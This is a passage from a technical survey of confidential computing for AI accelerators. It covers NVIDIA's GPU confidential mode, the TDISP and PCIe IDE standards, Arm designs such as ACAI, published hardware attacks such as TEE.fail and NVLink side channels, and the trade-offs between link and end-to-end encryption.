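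NVIDIA (2025) warns in its operations guide that unloading the driver destroys the session keys and that the GPU will not start a new session until a reset has scrubbed it. Without the required reset, an attacker could end a victim's session and open another while the victim's weights were still in memory. Operators keep the driver loaded between jobs to avoid accidental resets.

### What outside researchers found

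Gu and colleagues examined six routes that data takes between the VM and the GPU. On the route for management commands, they found that the driver encrypts each command's contents but leaves the command queue's metadata in plaintext, including the pointers to the next command to read or write. A host that changed these pointers might be able to reorder, repeat or omit commands, though it could not forge one.

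An attacker can easily find this queue because the first entry in its address table is the table's own address. The attacker can scan the host's memory page by page for a page that begins with its own address.

A host watching the queue could also estimate the size of a transfer from how long it takes. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU's management processor, and those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes.

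None of these findings exposed a prompt or a model's weights. But prompts and weights travel by the CUDA route, which Gu and colleagues could not assess because the software is closed. They tested one H100 with driver versions 550 and 570, and reported their findings to NVIDIA.

### Why copies have to stay in order

NVIDIA uses the order of messages to detect replays. According to Nertney, the VM and the GPU each keep a counter, use it as the nonce and increase it after every message. The receiver uses its own counter and ignores any nonce sent with the message.

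Suppose both counters are at 41. The VM encrypts block A with nonce 41 and block B with nonce 42. If the host delivers B first, the GPU tries to decrypt it with nonce 41, and the tag check fails. The check also fails if the host delivers A twice, because the GPU uses nonce 42 the second time.

Each direction has its own key, so a prompt and an answer can safely use the same nonce. Gu and colleagues report that several channels can share a copy engine's keys while keeping separate counters. As with Graviton's queues, it is unclear what prevents two channels from using the same nonce.

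The counters also slow down transfers. The VM cannot finish encrypting a block without its position in the sequence, so it normally waits until the GPU needs the data. The slowdown matters most when a model does not fit in GPU memory and the server has to keep moving weights or intermediate results in from the host.

*PipeLLM* (2024) presents software that encrypts such data in advance. Language models use memory in fairly regular patterns, so the software predicts which blocks the GPU will need and encrypts them with the nonces it expects them to have by then. If the prediction is right, the ciphertext is ready when the request arrives, because the software encrypted the data while the GPU was computing.

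After a wrong prediction, the software has to keep the two counters synchronized. Suppose it has encrypted A, B and C with nonces 41, 42 and 43, but after A the GPU needs C. The software can send a tiny dummy message with nonce 42 so that C is valid with nonce 43. If the GPU needs B later, the software has to encrypt it again with a new nonce.

In this example, the VM has encrypted both B and the dummy message with nonce 42. Reusing the nonce is safe only if the first ciphertext of B never leaves the VM's private memory, where the host cannot exploit the reuse.

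*PipeLLM* reports that confidential mode on an H100 cut throughput by up to 52.8 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter model and up to 88.2 per cent for a 66-billion-parameter one. Encrypting data in advance kept the loss below 19.6 per cent for models with 13 to 175 billion parameters. The tests involved heavy traffic between host and GPU, so a model that fits in GPU memory should lose much less.

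### What the encryption costs

The GPU computes at full speed on data in the protected region. Most of the overhead comes from moving data and sending commands.

Nertney puts the H100's encrypted transfer speed at about 4 GB per second, limited by the processor's encryption. At that speed, the 14 GB of weights in Llama-2-7B take 3.5 seconds to load. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports about 10 GB per second in its main transfer test on a B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper. The same paper reports only 3.5 GB per second in a separate comparison, versus 51.6 without protection. Adding processor threads did not help, because the software encrypts each GPU's traffic on a single core.

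Once a model is loaded, sending commands to the GPU adds more delay than copying bulk data. Submitting each piece of work to the B200 took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it. One simulated step of text generation required about 181 submissions, and the extra time made the step 2.4 times slower. Recording the whole step in advance and submitting it as a single unit reduced the slowdown to 4 per cent.

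Confidential mode can also cause delays when the server software copies tokens back from the GPU. Normally the GPU starts on the next token during the copy, but in this mode it had to wait. A patch that moves the copy to a separate thread removes most of the delay.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Slowdown | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, 8-billion-parameter model, unpatched software | 34 to 39% | The GPU waits for each token's copy |
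| One GPU, 72-billion-parameter model, patched software | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5%, across ten combinations of prompt and answer length | Remaining traffic with the host |
| Eight GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model, 2,048-token answers | About 3% | Encrypted traffic between GPUs |
| The same model with 256-token answers | 14% | The same traffic, spread over fewer tokens |
| Training on eight GPUs with 16-bit numbers | 11 to 13% | Encrypted traffic between GPUs |

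These tests, from the company Confidential.ai, compare the same machine with protection on and off. They exclude the time needed for attestation and starting the VM.

NVIDIA reports similar results for eight-GPU systems with the newer B300. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent across 14 configurations, with an average loss of about 4 per cent. Only two configurations lost 2 per cent or less, although NVIDIA advertises 98 per cent of normal performance in its post.

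### Whether NVIDIA encrypts GPU memory

Nertney states that the high-bandwidth memory inside the H100's package "is not encrypted", because NVIDIA considers it safe from common physical attack tools. The firewall and the limits on the engines protect the data there.

Some secondary accounts disagree, such as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, which describes data as encrypted even in GPU memory. NVIDIA's own wording may have contributed to the confusion, since the H100 white paper also refers in passing to keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". The white paper's explicit statement about the memory is better evidence.

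The evidence for Blackwell is less direct. The benchmark did not examine security, so its description is weak evidence that the B200 encrypts its memory. NVIDIA's 2026 post lists only two sources of overhead on Blackwell: submitting work and moving data between host and GPU. This suggests, but does not prove, that the memory works as it does on the H100.

NVIDIA's argument for leaving the H100's memory unencrypted does not apply to its RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card that supports confidential computing, because that card's memory chips are separate parts on the board and easier to probe.

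### Several GPUs, and what is in use

Large models need several GPUs, but the first H100 releases allowed a confidential VM only one. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which it says requires a server with eight H100 or H200 GPUs and a processor with a TEE. The VM receives all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. Gu and colleagues report that this mode encrypts traffic over PCIe but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext to preserve speed, so someone who tapped those links could read it.

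Blackwell closes this gap by encrypting NVLink traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) list confidential computing for only one B200 per VM, but by 2026 B200 and B300 systems could protect up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink. In the B200 tests, this encryption reduced the speed of large copies between GPUs by about 11 per cent, and small writes took about four times as long to arrive.

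NVIDIA also meant Blackwell to eliminate bounce buffers. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a GPU that reads and writes the VM's private memory directly while PCIe hardware encrypts the link. This design depends on TDISP, a standard for admitting a device into a VM's trust boundary, and on support from the processor and the operating system.

That support has arrived slowly. Gu and colleagues cite the notes for NVIDIA's driver version 590, under which both Hopper and Blackwell still used bounce buffers. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026. In June, the B200 benchmark still described direct access as unavailable on the system it tested. In late 2026, encrypted copying through bounce buffers is therefore the method with published measurements, and direct access has not yet replaced it.

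Some ordinary GPU features are also missing. NVIDIA's operations guide lists no support for dividing a GPU into isolated parts, so tenants cannot share one as they could with Graviton. A network card also cannot transfer data directly to or from GPU memory, so data moving between servers has to pass through the confidential VMs at both ends. This makes it harder to spread one model over many machines.

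NVIDIA's next GPU generation extends the protected area from a server to a rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA also makes the CPUs, but they are still inside the trust boundary.

### Reliance on the processor's TEE

The main objection to NVIDIA's design, which also applies to Graviton, is that the GPU's protection depends on a TEE on the host's processor. An attacker who breaks into the confidential VM gets the prompts, the answers and the keys for traffic with the GPU. GuardAIn and ITX avoid this dependence.

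In return, existing CUDA programs run without changes, and the VM can do the work around the model, such as converting text into tokens and scheduling requests. This is a large practical advantage, but the design makes the GPU's security no better than the processor's. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of security flaws in AMD's confidential VMs and four of flaws in Intel's. Firmware updates can fix many such flaws, but not all.

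In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a physical attack on servers with DDR5 memory. They placed a device built from inexpensive parts between a processor and a memory module and recorded the encrypted traffic. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. By looking for repeated ciphertext, the researchers recovered secret keys, including the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation evidence.

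An attacker with such a key can produce valid evidence for a confidential VM that does not exist. The attacker then runs an ordinary VM and connects it to an NVIDIA GPU. The GPU's report passes every check because the GPU is genuine, but its session keys are in memory that the attacker can read. TEE.fail worked without extracting any secret from the GPU.

Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. NVIDIA cited physical security in data centres as an additional safeguard.

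These replies seem inconsistent with NVIDIA's own goals for the H100. Nertney lists "basic physical attacks" among the threats the design should resist, and gives the example of a device inserted into the connection to DDR memory. TEE.fail used such a device. NVIDIA cannot meet this goal on its own, because the vulnerable memory is attached to the CPU.

The attack requires physical access to a server, but the attacker can then use a stolen key to make false claims about VMs on other machines. A data owner can reduce this risk by accepting evidence only from processors that a trusted data centre has identified as its own. That helps against an outsider who attacks a privately owned server, but not against a dishonest cloud operator, who already has physical access to the approved machines.

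## TDISP: locking a device's configuration before it may touch protected memory

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard that lets a PCIe device read and write a confidential VM's private memory directly, without bounce buffers. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, issued version 1.0 in July 2022. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) describes it as an optional extension of PCIe that took almost two years to develop.

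Bounce buffers are slow because software has to encrypt and copy everything that passes between the VM and the device. *ACAI* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, 2024), a design for Arm processors, counts three copies and two software encryption or decryption steps for each transfer through a bounce buffer. With direct access, it counts one copy and no software encryption, because hardware at both ends of the connection protects the traffic.

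A device with direct access to a VM's protected memory could read the VM's secrets or overwrite its data. The host still chooses the device's addresses and settings, as it does for any hardware. The VM therefore needs to know which device it is connected to and how that device is configured. Under TDISP, the device locks its configuration, the VM inspects it, and the device gets access only if the VM approves.

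### The parties and their messages

TDISP controls access for each interface, which can be a whole GPU or a part of one that appears to the host as a separate device. An interface can belong to only one VM at a time.

Two trusted security managers, one on the processor and one on the device, enforce the protocol. They exchange messages in an encrypted session set up with SPDM, a standard for authenticating devices. The host copies these messages to and from a mailbox on the device but cannot read or forge them. It can refuse to deliver them, but TDISP does not try to prevent denial of service.

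When the host first connects the device, the processor's security manager opens this session, collects the device's certificates and signed firmware measurements, and sets up link encryption. It does this once per device, even if the device has several interfaces.

### From unlocked to running

Intel (2023), in a guide for device makers, sets out what each of the four interface states permits.

| State | What the host may change | Can the device access the VM's private memory? | How the interface leaves the state |
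|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Any setting | No | A lock request |
| Locked | Only settings that do not affect security | No | A start request, once the VM has approved |
| Running | Only settings that do not affect security | Yes | A stop request |
| Error | Nothing that would restore access | No | A stop request, or automatically once the device has cleared the VM's data |

A forbidden change moves a locked or running interface to the error state.

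Intel (2025) describes the whole sequence in its specification for TDX Connect, which adds TDISP support to the confidential VMs on Intel processors. For a GPU, it works like this:

1. The host assigns addresses to the GPU's BARs and chooses its settings. The interface is unlocked, so the VM must not put secrets in it, though it can already use the GPU as an ordinary device.
2. The VM asks the host to bind the interface to it. The processor's security manager sends `LOCK_INTERFACE_REQUEST`. The device checks that its configuration is safe, deals with any requests left over from the unlocked state, and locks.
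3. The security manager sends `GET_DEVICE_INTERFACE_REPORT`. The host passes the device's answer to the VM, along with the certificates and firmware measurements.
4. The host prepares two mappings. One lets the VM reach the GPU's protected memory, and the other lets the GPU reach the VM's private memory by DMA. Both are marked "pending" and do not work yet.
5. The VM checks the device's identity, firmware and settings, and which of its address ranges are protected. If it approves, it accepts the two mappings, which makes them active on the processor.
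6. The VM asks for the interface to start. The security manager sends `START_INTERFACE_REQUEST`, and the interface enters the running state. The GPU can now read and write the VM's private memory.

Between steps 5 and 6, the processor would allow the GPU to access protected memory, but the GPU must not send any DMA requests until it is running, so access depends on both the processor and the GPU.

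The host delivers the documents the VM checks in step 5, so it could try to alter them. To detect this, Intel's security manager, the TDX module, keeps a hash of each original. The VM hashes what it received, and the module compares the results with its own hashes. The firmware measurements may date from when the host first connected the device, so the VM can also ask for new ones, which the device signs together with a random number the VM chose.

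A locked device may still be able to update its firmware while running, unless the lock request forbids it. The device's report shows whether updates are possible, but according to Intel's device guide, the TDX module ignores this field and leaves the decision to the VM. A VM that doesn't check the field could approve one version of the firmware and later send its secrets to another.

### If the VM accepted an unlocked device

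Suppose a VM inspected a GPU and accepted it before the configuration was locked:

1. The VM reads the GPU's settings, finds that all debugging features are off, and approves them.
2. The host, which can still change the settings, turns on a feature that exposes the GPU's memory.
3. The VM starts the GPU and sends it a model's weights.
4. The host reads the weights through the debugging feature.

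The settings were correct when the VM checked them, so more care in step 1 would not have helped. GuardAIn avoids the same time-of-check flaw by locking the task queue before verifying it. Under TDISP, the host's change in step 2 would put the interface in the error state, and the GPU would not start.

A host could also try to reset the interface after the VM has checked it, then reconfigure and relock it. The device therefore answers each lock request with a new random value that the start request must repeat, so a start request prepared for the earlier lock fails. Cadence lists this mismatch among the conditions that produce a TDISP error message.

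### Errors and the return to unlocked

A locked or running interface enters the error state if the host resets it, changes its identifier on the bus or moves its protected memory to another address, or if the link encryption fails. The device then immediately stops its DMA and rejects all access to its protected memory.

A device that enters the error state does not have to alert the VM, because the host could block or delay the warning. The VM has to detect the error itself, which it can do by reading the device's registers or querying the interface's state. Reads from a device in the error state usually return all ones (0xFFFFFFFF for a 32-bit register), so Intel advises device makers to design registers in which that value can only mean an error.

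The device must clear the VM's confidential data before an interface returns to the unlocked state. On a normal stop request, it first completes or discards any traffic in progress, then clears the data. The guide lists an interface's state after a full reset as unlocked in the text but error in a table. In either case, the device must clear the VM's data and all encryption keys. This requirement closes the forced-reset gap that GuardAIn leaves open.

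The device uses a tag in each read request to match the reply to the request. If an interface sends a read, fails, restarts and reuses the tag before the old reply arrives, it could accept that reply as the answer to the new request. The device therefore has to keep track of which tags are still waiting for replies, or stay in the error state until the replies arrive or time out.

After the stop request, the host must also remove the DMA mapping on the processor's side. It blocks the mapping, clears the copies of it cached in the IOMMU, and then removes it. The TDX module enforces this order and prevents the host from freeing a page of the VM's memory until the caches are clear.

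The VM must not rely on the host's report that the device is gone. Intel warns that a VM should read the interface's state from the TDX module before reusing the memory it had shared. Otherwise, if the host falsely reported that it had stopped the GPU, the GPU could still read and write memory that the VM was now using for something else.

### Encrypting the connection with PCIe IDE

Direct access sends data across PCIe without software encryption, so the hardware has to encrypt it. PCIe does this with Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which protects each packet with AES-GCM. TDX Connect uses 256-bit keys.

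An encrypted connection is called a stream. A link stream covers one hop between two directly connected ports. With link streams, a switch between the GPU and the processor decrypts each packet and encrypts it again for the next hop, so the switch has to be trusted. A selective stream runs from the GPU to the processor, and switches on the path forward its packets without being able to decrypt them. TDX Connect uses only selective streams, which keeps switches outside the trust boundary.

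NVIDIA's bounce-buffer traffic uses message counters as nonces, but a single counter would not work here. PCIe sorts packets into three classes: writes that need no reply, requests that need one (such as reads), and replies. To keep traffic from jamming, it lets some packets overtake others, such as a write passing a waiting read. With a single counter, the receiver would reject that write because it arrived out of order.

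IDE gives each of the three packet classes its own counter and key in each direction, so one stream has six keys. The write and the read therefore each match the receiver's counter for their class, and two packets with the same number never share a key. The receiver also keeps counts that should reveal when a read or reply has overtaken a write, which PCIe normally forbids. However, flaws disclosed in 2025 could let some packets arrive out of order or too late without detection.

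Each encrypted packet also has a marker, the T bit, that shows whether it comes from a trusted environment. The bit is needed because a device may send ordinary traffic over the same encrypted stream. The packet's authentication tag covers the bit, so any change in transit can be detected. The processor's root port, where the PCIe connection enters the chip, decrypts the packet and passes the T bit to the IOMMU. On Intel processors, only DMA requests with the bit set can reach a VM's private memory.

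The two ends can change keys without stopping traffic, provided they do it in the right order:

1. The security manager loads new keys into both ends, which continue to use the old ones.
2. Both receivers get ready to accept the new keys.
3. Both transmitters switch to the new keys.
4. When a receiver gets its first packet under a new key, it stops accepting the old one.

If a transmitter switched before the other end's receiver was ready, the receiver could not check the packet. When a check fails, the receiver discards that packet and everything after it on the stream, and every interface that depends on the stream goes into the error state.

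IDE protects data only between the two ports.

### Support in Intel, AMD and Arm processors

TDISP specifies how the device behaves, and each processor maker has its own way of admitting an approved device to a VM's memory.

Intel's TDX Connect gives the IOMMU a second set of translation tables, which only the TDX module can change. The IOMMU uses these for requests with the T bit set and the hypervisor's tables for the rest. Once the VM accepts a device, the module points the device's entry to the page tables that the VM's processor cores use. The hypervisor therefore cannot map the same address to one page for the VM and another for the GPU.

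AMD's counterpart is SEV Trusted I/O (SEV-TIO). AMD says the VM retrieves the device's identity and configuration and, if it accepts them, shares private memory directly with the device.

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) provides confidential VMs, which Arm calls realms. Its RME Device Assignment extension is meant to let devices use a realm's memory.

Support is still incomplete. Intel stated in 2025 that its Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect, but expected operating systems and devices to be ready only later that year. The specification for how a VM and hypervisor coordinate TDX Connect was still a draft in February 2026 (Intel, 2026). AMD's *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* was at revision 0.91 in July 2025. *Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes device assignment on Arm as a high-level concept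 without a complete hardware implementation.

Linux 6.19 added link encryption and device authentication, which cover the first stage of the process, before the host binds an interface to a VM. NVIDIA's B200 accelerator still used bounce buffers in the June 2026 benchmark.

### ACAI: extending Arm's memory checks to accelerators

ACAI (Sridhara et al., USENIX Security 2024) shows in detail how a processor can enforce direct access using Arm's existing hardware specifications without changes.

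CCA divides physical memory into four "worlds": one for realms, one for the hypervisor, one for the most privileged firmware, called the monitor, and one for software for Arm's older security system. A table records which world each small block of memory belongs to, and the hardware checks it on every access.

The SMMU can apply the same check to devices, but the check distinguishes only between worlds. It would keep an ordinary network card out of a realm's memory, but not another realm's GPU. ACAI therefore adds a second check, using translation tables in the SMMU that list the pages each device may reach.

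Suppose a GPU reads a prompt from its realm's memory:

1. The GPU sends an encrypted read request with its identifier and the T bit set.
2. The root port looks up the key for that identifier and decrypts the request. A device can put any identifier in its packets, but a forged one leads to the wrong key, so decryption fails and the root port discards the request.
3. The root port labels the request as realm traffic. The SMMU looks up the address in that GPU's table, which contains only pages shared by its own realm.
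4. The hardware checks that the page really belongs to the realm world, then returns the data.

The hypervisor normally programs the SMMU. ACAI moves the SMMU's tables into the monitor's memory, so the hypervisor must request each change from the monitor. The monitor rejects any request that would alter a realm device's mappings. Separate trusted firmware that manages the realms confirms that each page is mapped the same way for the GPU as for its realm, and that no other device can access the page.

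The order of set-up matters here too. The hypervisor first gives up its access to the GPU's BARs and configuration registers. The monitor then sets the link keys before collecting the GPU's attestation report. An attacker who swaps the GPU after the keys are set gains nothing, because the replacement does not have them. If the monitor collected the report first, an attacker could let it check a genuine GPU, then swap in another device to receive the keys.

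ACAI attaches a GPU only when it creates a realm and detaches it only when it destroys the realm. TDISP allows both while a VM is running, which is more flexible but gives the host more transitions to interfere with.

### What the ACAI measurements show

ACAI's average overhead was 43.5 per cent for GPU programs and 12.1 per cent for FPGA programs, compared with running the same programs with no protection on the processor or the accelerator. These figures include the overhead of CCA itself. The tests used nine standard GPU programs, for tasks such as graph search and image processing, and four small FPGA programs for matrix calculations.

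The figures are estimates, because no processor with CCA was available. Sridhara and colleagues ran the software on Arm's simulator, which counts instructions accurately but does not measure time, and timed some individual operations on an older Armv8 board. The GPU was a GeForce GTX 460 SE, which has no TEE. Its real traffic bypassed the simulated SMMU, so they replayed recorded traffic through the SMMU separately. The figures exclude the one-time overhead of setting up IDE. The largest GPU program moved only 71 MB, so 43.5 per cent is a poor guide to the slowdown of a language model on a modern accelerator.

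ACAI does better in the comparison with bounce buffers, though this comparison is also rough. With software encryption, the GPU programs needed on average 26.8 times as many instructions as with ACAI. Running software encryption on a simulator exaggerates the overhead of bounce buffers, so the researchers also estimated that overhead on a board with AES instructions. There, protecting the transfers took 16 to 19 times as long as with ACAI, which is closer to one order of magnitude than to the two the paper reports.

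Much of ACAI's remaining overhead comes from asking the firmware to share memory before each DMA transfer. An optimised version shares all of the realm's memory when the realm starts. This made the GPU programs 26.05 per cent faster on average and the FPGA programs 3.1 per cent faster, but it also lets the accelerator reach everything in the realm, including data that no job needs.

### More speed, but more to trust

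Existing programs can use direct access as they are. ACAI added 320 lines to the realm's Linux kernel but needed no changes to applications, accelerator drivers or CUDA-style runtimes. GuardAIn and ITX, by contrast, need a specially prepared model.

This protection requires the data owner to trust the processor, the VM's operating system and the accelerator's driver. Sridhara and colleagues put ACAI's trusted computing base for GPUs at about 26.1 million lines of code, nearly all of it already present in a confidential VM. ACAI added 3,704 lines. A bug in the guest kernel could expose a prompt even if every TDISP step happened in the right order.

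CAGE, a rival Arm design by Wang, Lu and colleagues, avoids part of this by leaving the accelerator driver outside the trust boundary. The driver schedules stand-in tasks that contain no secrets, much as in *TZ-LLM*, and the monitor replaces them with the real ones. CAGE's overhead was 9.61 to 16.30 per cent. That is much lower than ACAI's result for GPUs, but the two teams used different accelerators and test systems, so the results are not directly comparable.

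NVIDIA's bounce-buffer design already requires trust in the processor, the guest operating system and the driver, so moving to direct access requires little additional trust in them. The larger change is that a faulty or compromised GPU can do more harm to the VM. With bounce buffers, the GPU can reach only what the VM puts in shared memory, whereas with TDX Connect it uses the VM's own page tables and can potentially reach any of the VM's private memory. A VM that accepts even one interface must also trust the security manager of the entire device, including when other tenants are using the rest of it.

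## What link encryption and end-to-end encryption each leave exposed

TDISP encrypts the connection between the host's processor and the accelerator. With GuardAIn and ITX, data owners encrypt their data for the accelerator itself. The two methods protect different parts of the route, but either can be enough on its own. Which one is enough depends mainly on whether the data owner trusts a TEE on the host's processor.

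### One batch of data, three ways

Suppose a clinic sends patient notes to a language model on a rented accelerator. The notes cross the internet to the host, wait in host memory, and then cross PCIe to the accelerator's memory.

With link encryption alone, host software decrypts the notes when they arrive from the internet and stores them as plaintext. The processor's PCIe port encrypts them on the way out, and the accelerator's port decrypts them on the way in. Someone who taps the wire can't read the notes, but the host already has them in plaintext. The host can also read them from the accelerator's memory, because the ports encrypt and decrypt the host's requests in the same way. TDISP prevents both reads, because a confidential VM rather than host software receives the notes, and the accelerator rejects the host's requests for protected memory.

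With end-to-end encryption alone, the clinic encrypts the notes with a key that it shares only with the chip. The host stores the ciphertext and sends it across PCIe unchanged. The chip blocks the host's access, decrypts the notes, and returns encrypted results. The host never has the key, but whoever controls it can still see how much data it carries and when. The host may also write the commands that control how the chip processes the notes.

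When link encryption and end-to-end encryption are used together, the ports encrypt the clinic's ciphertext a second time, which adds little protection for the notes. Link encryption does protect any plaintext commands sent with the notes, because someone tapping the wire can no longer read or change them. The host still can, since it writes the commands before the port encrypts them.

The table shows what an attacker in each position could get. The last two columns apply when the host is untrusted, the chip locks its memory before decrypting, and nothing authenticates the commands separately.

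| Attacker's position | Link encryption alone | Link encryption with a CPU TEE | End-to-end encryption alone | End-to-end and link encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host software | The notes | Sizes and timing | Sizes, timing and commands, which it can change | Sizes, timing and commands, which it can change |
| Host memory bus | The notes | Encrypted memory, from which TEE.fail recovered keys | Encrypted notes and plaintext commands | Encrypted notes and plaintext commands |
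| PCIe wire | Sizes, timing and addresses | Sizes, timing and addresses | Sizes, timing, addresses and commands, which the attacker can change | Sizes, timing and addresses |
| PCIe switch | The notes, if each hop has its own encryption | Sizes, timing and addresses, with selective streams | Sizes, timing, addresses and commands, which the attacker can change | Commands, if each hop has its own encryption |
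| Link between accelerators | Any plaintext the chips exchange | Any plaintext the chips exchange | Any plaintext the chips exchange | Any plaintext the chips exchange |
| Accelerator memory, by probing | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext |

Even with link encryption, addresses stay readable on the wire because switches must read them to route packets, but each packet's tag reveals any change to them.

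The last two rows of the table are the same in every column because PCIe encryption ends at the accelerator's port and end-to-end encryption ends when the chip decrypts the data. Data that then moves to another accelerator, or to a separate memory chip on the board, needs its own protection.

### Commands, sizes and timing

Encrypting data does not protect a computation if the host can rearrange its steps. Vaswani and colleagues make this criticism of GuardNN, an earlier design that also tried to remove the host's processor from the trusted computing base. GuardNN gave the accelerator instructions for decrypting inputs and encrypting outputs, but an attacker who controlled the host's processor could reorder instructions.

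GuardAIn authenticates the model's routines and their order, though apparently not the addresses of their data. ITX protects more, because the owner encrypts the whole compiled program and the host cannot control the computation. Under ITX, the IPU's read requests still cross PCIe unencrypted, so the host can see which addresses the chip reads.

AES-GCM authenticates data but does not hide its size. The ciphertext is as long as the plaintext, so without padding the host can estimate how many tokens a prompt contains. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that someone watching an IPU can learn the number and size of the minibatches, the small groups of examples a model processes together in training, but they consider this a minor leak. That seems fair for training, where minibatches usually have a fixed size, but the lengths of a chatbot's prompts and answers vary with their content and so can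 reveal something about it.

Timing can reveal more, but ITX limits this leak because its compiler schedules the whole job in advance, so the host can measure the time for a batch but not for each layer. The attack by Hunt and colleagues, which distinguished images by timing each GPU routine, would therefore have much less timing information to use. Vaswani and colleagues also suggest checking at compile time whether memory accesses depend on the data, and adding padding where they do.

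Link encryption hides the contents of transfers but leaves their size and timing exposed. Gu and colleagues estimated the sizes of encrypted transfers on an H100 from their timing. They also cite earlier work in which researchers reconstructed neural networks by snooping on memory and PCIe buses. Encrypting those buses makes such attacks harder.

The links between accelerators leak in the same way. Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, studied NVLink and found two signals: delays when programs compete for the link, and performance counters that show communication patterns. These were enough to tell apart 18 scientific and deep learning applications running in the same virtual machine. On Google Cloud, an attack from a different virtual machine gathered information about a victim's work in the graphics program Blender, with an F1 score above 88 per cent. (The F1 score combines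 the rates of missed and false identifications.)

Encrypting NVLink would not remove either signal, because both depend on the traffic's pattern, not its contents. Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting access to the counters and making clocks less precise. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that NVIDIA's confidential mode disables detailed profiling and restricts one kind of precise timer, although another GPU clock still worked well enough to time the benchmark's own tests. A confidential VM that has all the linked GPUs to itself is safer, because no other tenant can compete for the links.

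### When each method is enough

Dhar et al. and Vaswani et al. argue that encryption from the owner to the chip is enough, even when the host is untrusted. TDISP's designers instead paired link encryption with a CPU TEE.

Dhar and colleagues object that PCIe link encryption "requires a trusted motherboard/chipset/cloud provider", which is only partly right. With a selective stream, the motherboard's wires and switches carry ciphertext they cannot decrypt. But the stream ends inside the host's processor, so the data owner has to trust that chip and its maker. The objection is stronger for the cloud provider, since TEE.fail showed what someone with physical access to a server can do.

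Vaswani and colleagues view TDISP more favorably. They describe it as more efficient than their own protocol and more transparent to software, because hardware encrypts the traffic and programs do not have to manage nonces. They object that the data owner must trust the operating system, drivers and other software inside the confidential VM.

End-to-end encryption prevents the host from helping with any work that needs plaintext. Dhar and colleagues assume that the user's browser turns the prompt into tokens before encrypting it. The chip returns an encrypted list of scores for the possible next tokens. One of these tokens must then be chosen and fed back to the model, but the paper does not say where this happens. If the browser does it, every token of the answer needs a round trip over the internet. A service that also searches documents or filters prompts would need a trusted place to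 do that too.

End-to-end encryption is enough when the chip authenticates every command that could move secret data, the owner can accept leaks of size and timing, and no other software needs the plaintext. Link encryption with a CPU TEE is enough when the owner trusts the processor, the software in the VM and the physical security of the data centre. Both approaches also assume that the accelerator itself works correctly and that any links to other accelerators are safe.

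Combining link encryption with end-to-end encryption adds little protection when the host is untrusted. The combination helps against an intruder who can tap the PCIe wire but does not control the host, whereas a dishonest cloud operator can tap the wire and control the host.

Combining link and end-to-end encryption is more useful when a confidential VM issues the commands and the data stays encrypted until it reaches the chip. An attacker who broke into the VM would then control the commands but lack the key to the data. The chip would still have to check the commands, because a compromised VM could try to copy one customer's data into another customer's output.

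### Splitting a model across chips

When a model is too large for one accelerator, the chips running it have to exchange intermediate results. These results are plaintext derived from the user's data, and neither the owner's encryption nor PCIe link encryption covers them.

How much the chips exchange depends on how the operator divides the work:

- In data parallelism, each chip has a full copy of the model and handles different requests. GuardAIn can run separately on each chip, but the model still has to fit on one.
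- In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds some of the layers. It would encrypt its output, and the next chip would decrypt it.
- In tensor parallelism, the chips share the work within each layer and have to combine their results repeatedly. They would encrypt and decrypt the data at every exchange.

The link between Ascend 910A chips carries 480 gigabits, or 60 GB, per second, while GuardAIn's AI CPUs encrypt at 6.1 GB per second at best and 1.6 at worst:

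60 ÷ 6.1 ≈ 10

60 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 38

Encryption would therefore limit the link to between a tenth and a thirty-eighth of its normal speed.

The effect on a real model depends on how much data it sends. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 takes up 146.9 GB, so it needs at least five 910A chips. It has 80 layers and represents each token between layers as 8,192 two-byte numbers, so a 2,000-token prompt produces about 33 MB at each boundary.

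With tensor parallelism, the chips normally combine their results twice per layer, or 160 times per pass. In the common ring method with eight chips, each chip sends 1.75 times the size of the combined result each time, or about 9.2 GB per pass. The table gives rough estimates for one 2,000-token prompt, ignoring fixed delays.

| Method | Data sent by one chip | Time to send at the link's full speed | Time to encrypt at 6.1 GB per second | Time to encrypt at 1.6 GB per second |
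|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline parallelism | 33 MB | 0.5 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds |
| Tensor parallelism, eight chips | 9.2 GB | 0.15 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 5.7 seconds |

Each chip must also decrypt what it receives. In tensor parallelism it receives as much as it sends, so the same four AI CPUs would be busy for 3 seconds at their peak speed and more than 11 seconds at the lower speed. That would cancel much of the benefit of sharing the work. Pipeline parallelism looks feasible, because with five chips and four boundaries, encryption and decryption would add about 43 milliseconds at peak speed.

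Dhar and colleagues conclude that most ways of splitting a model would require dedicated encryption hardware. Encrypting 60 GB per second would take four engines like ITX's, which handle 16 GB per second each, and decrypting at the same rate would take four more. The chips would also need to attest to one another and agree on keys.

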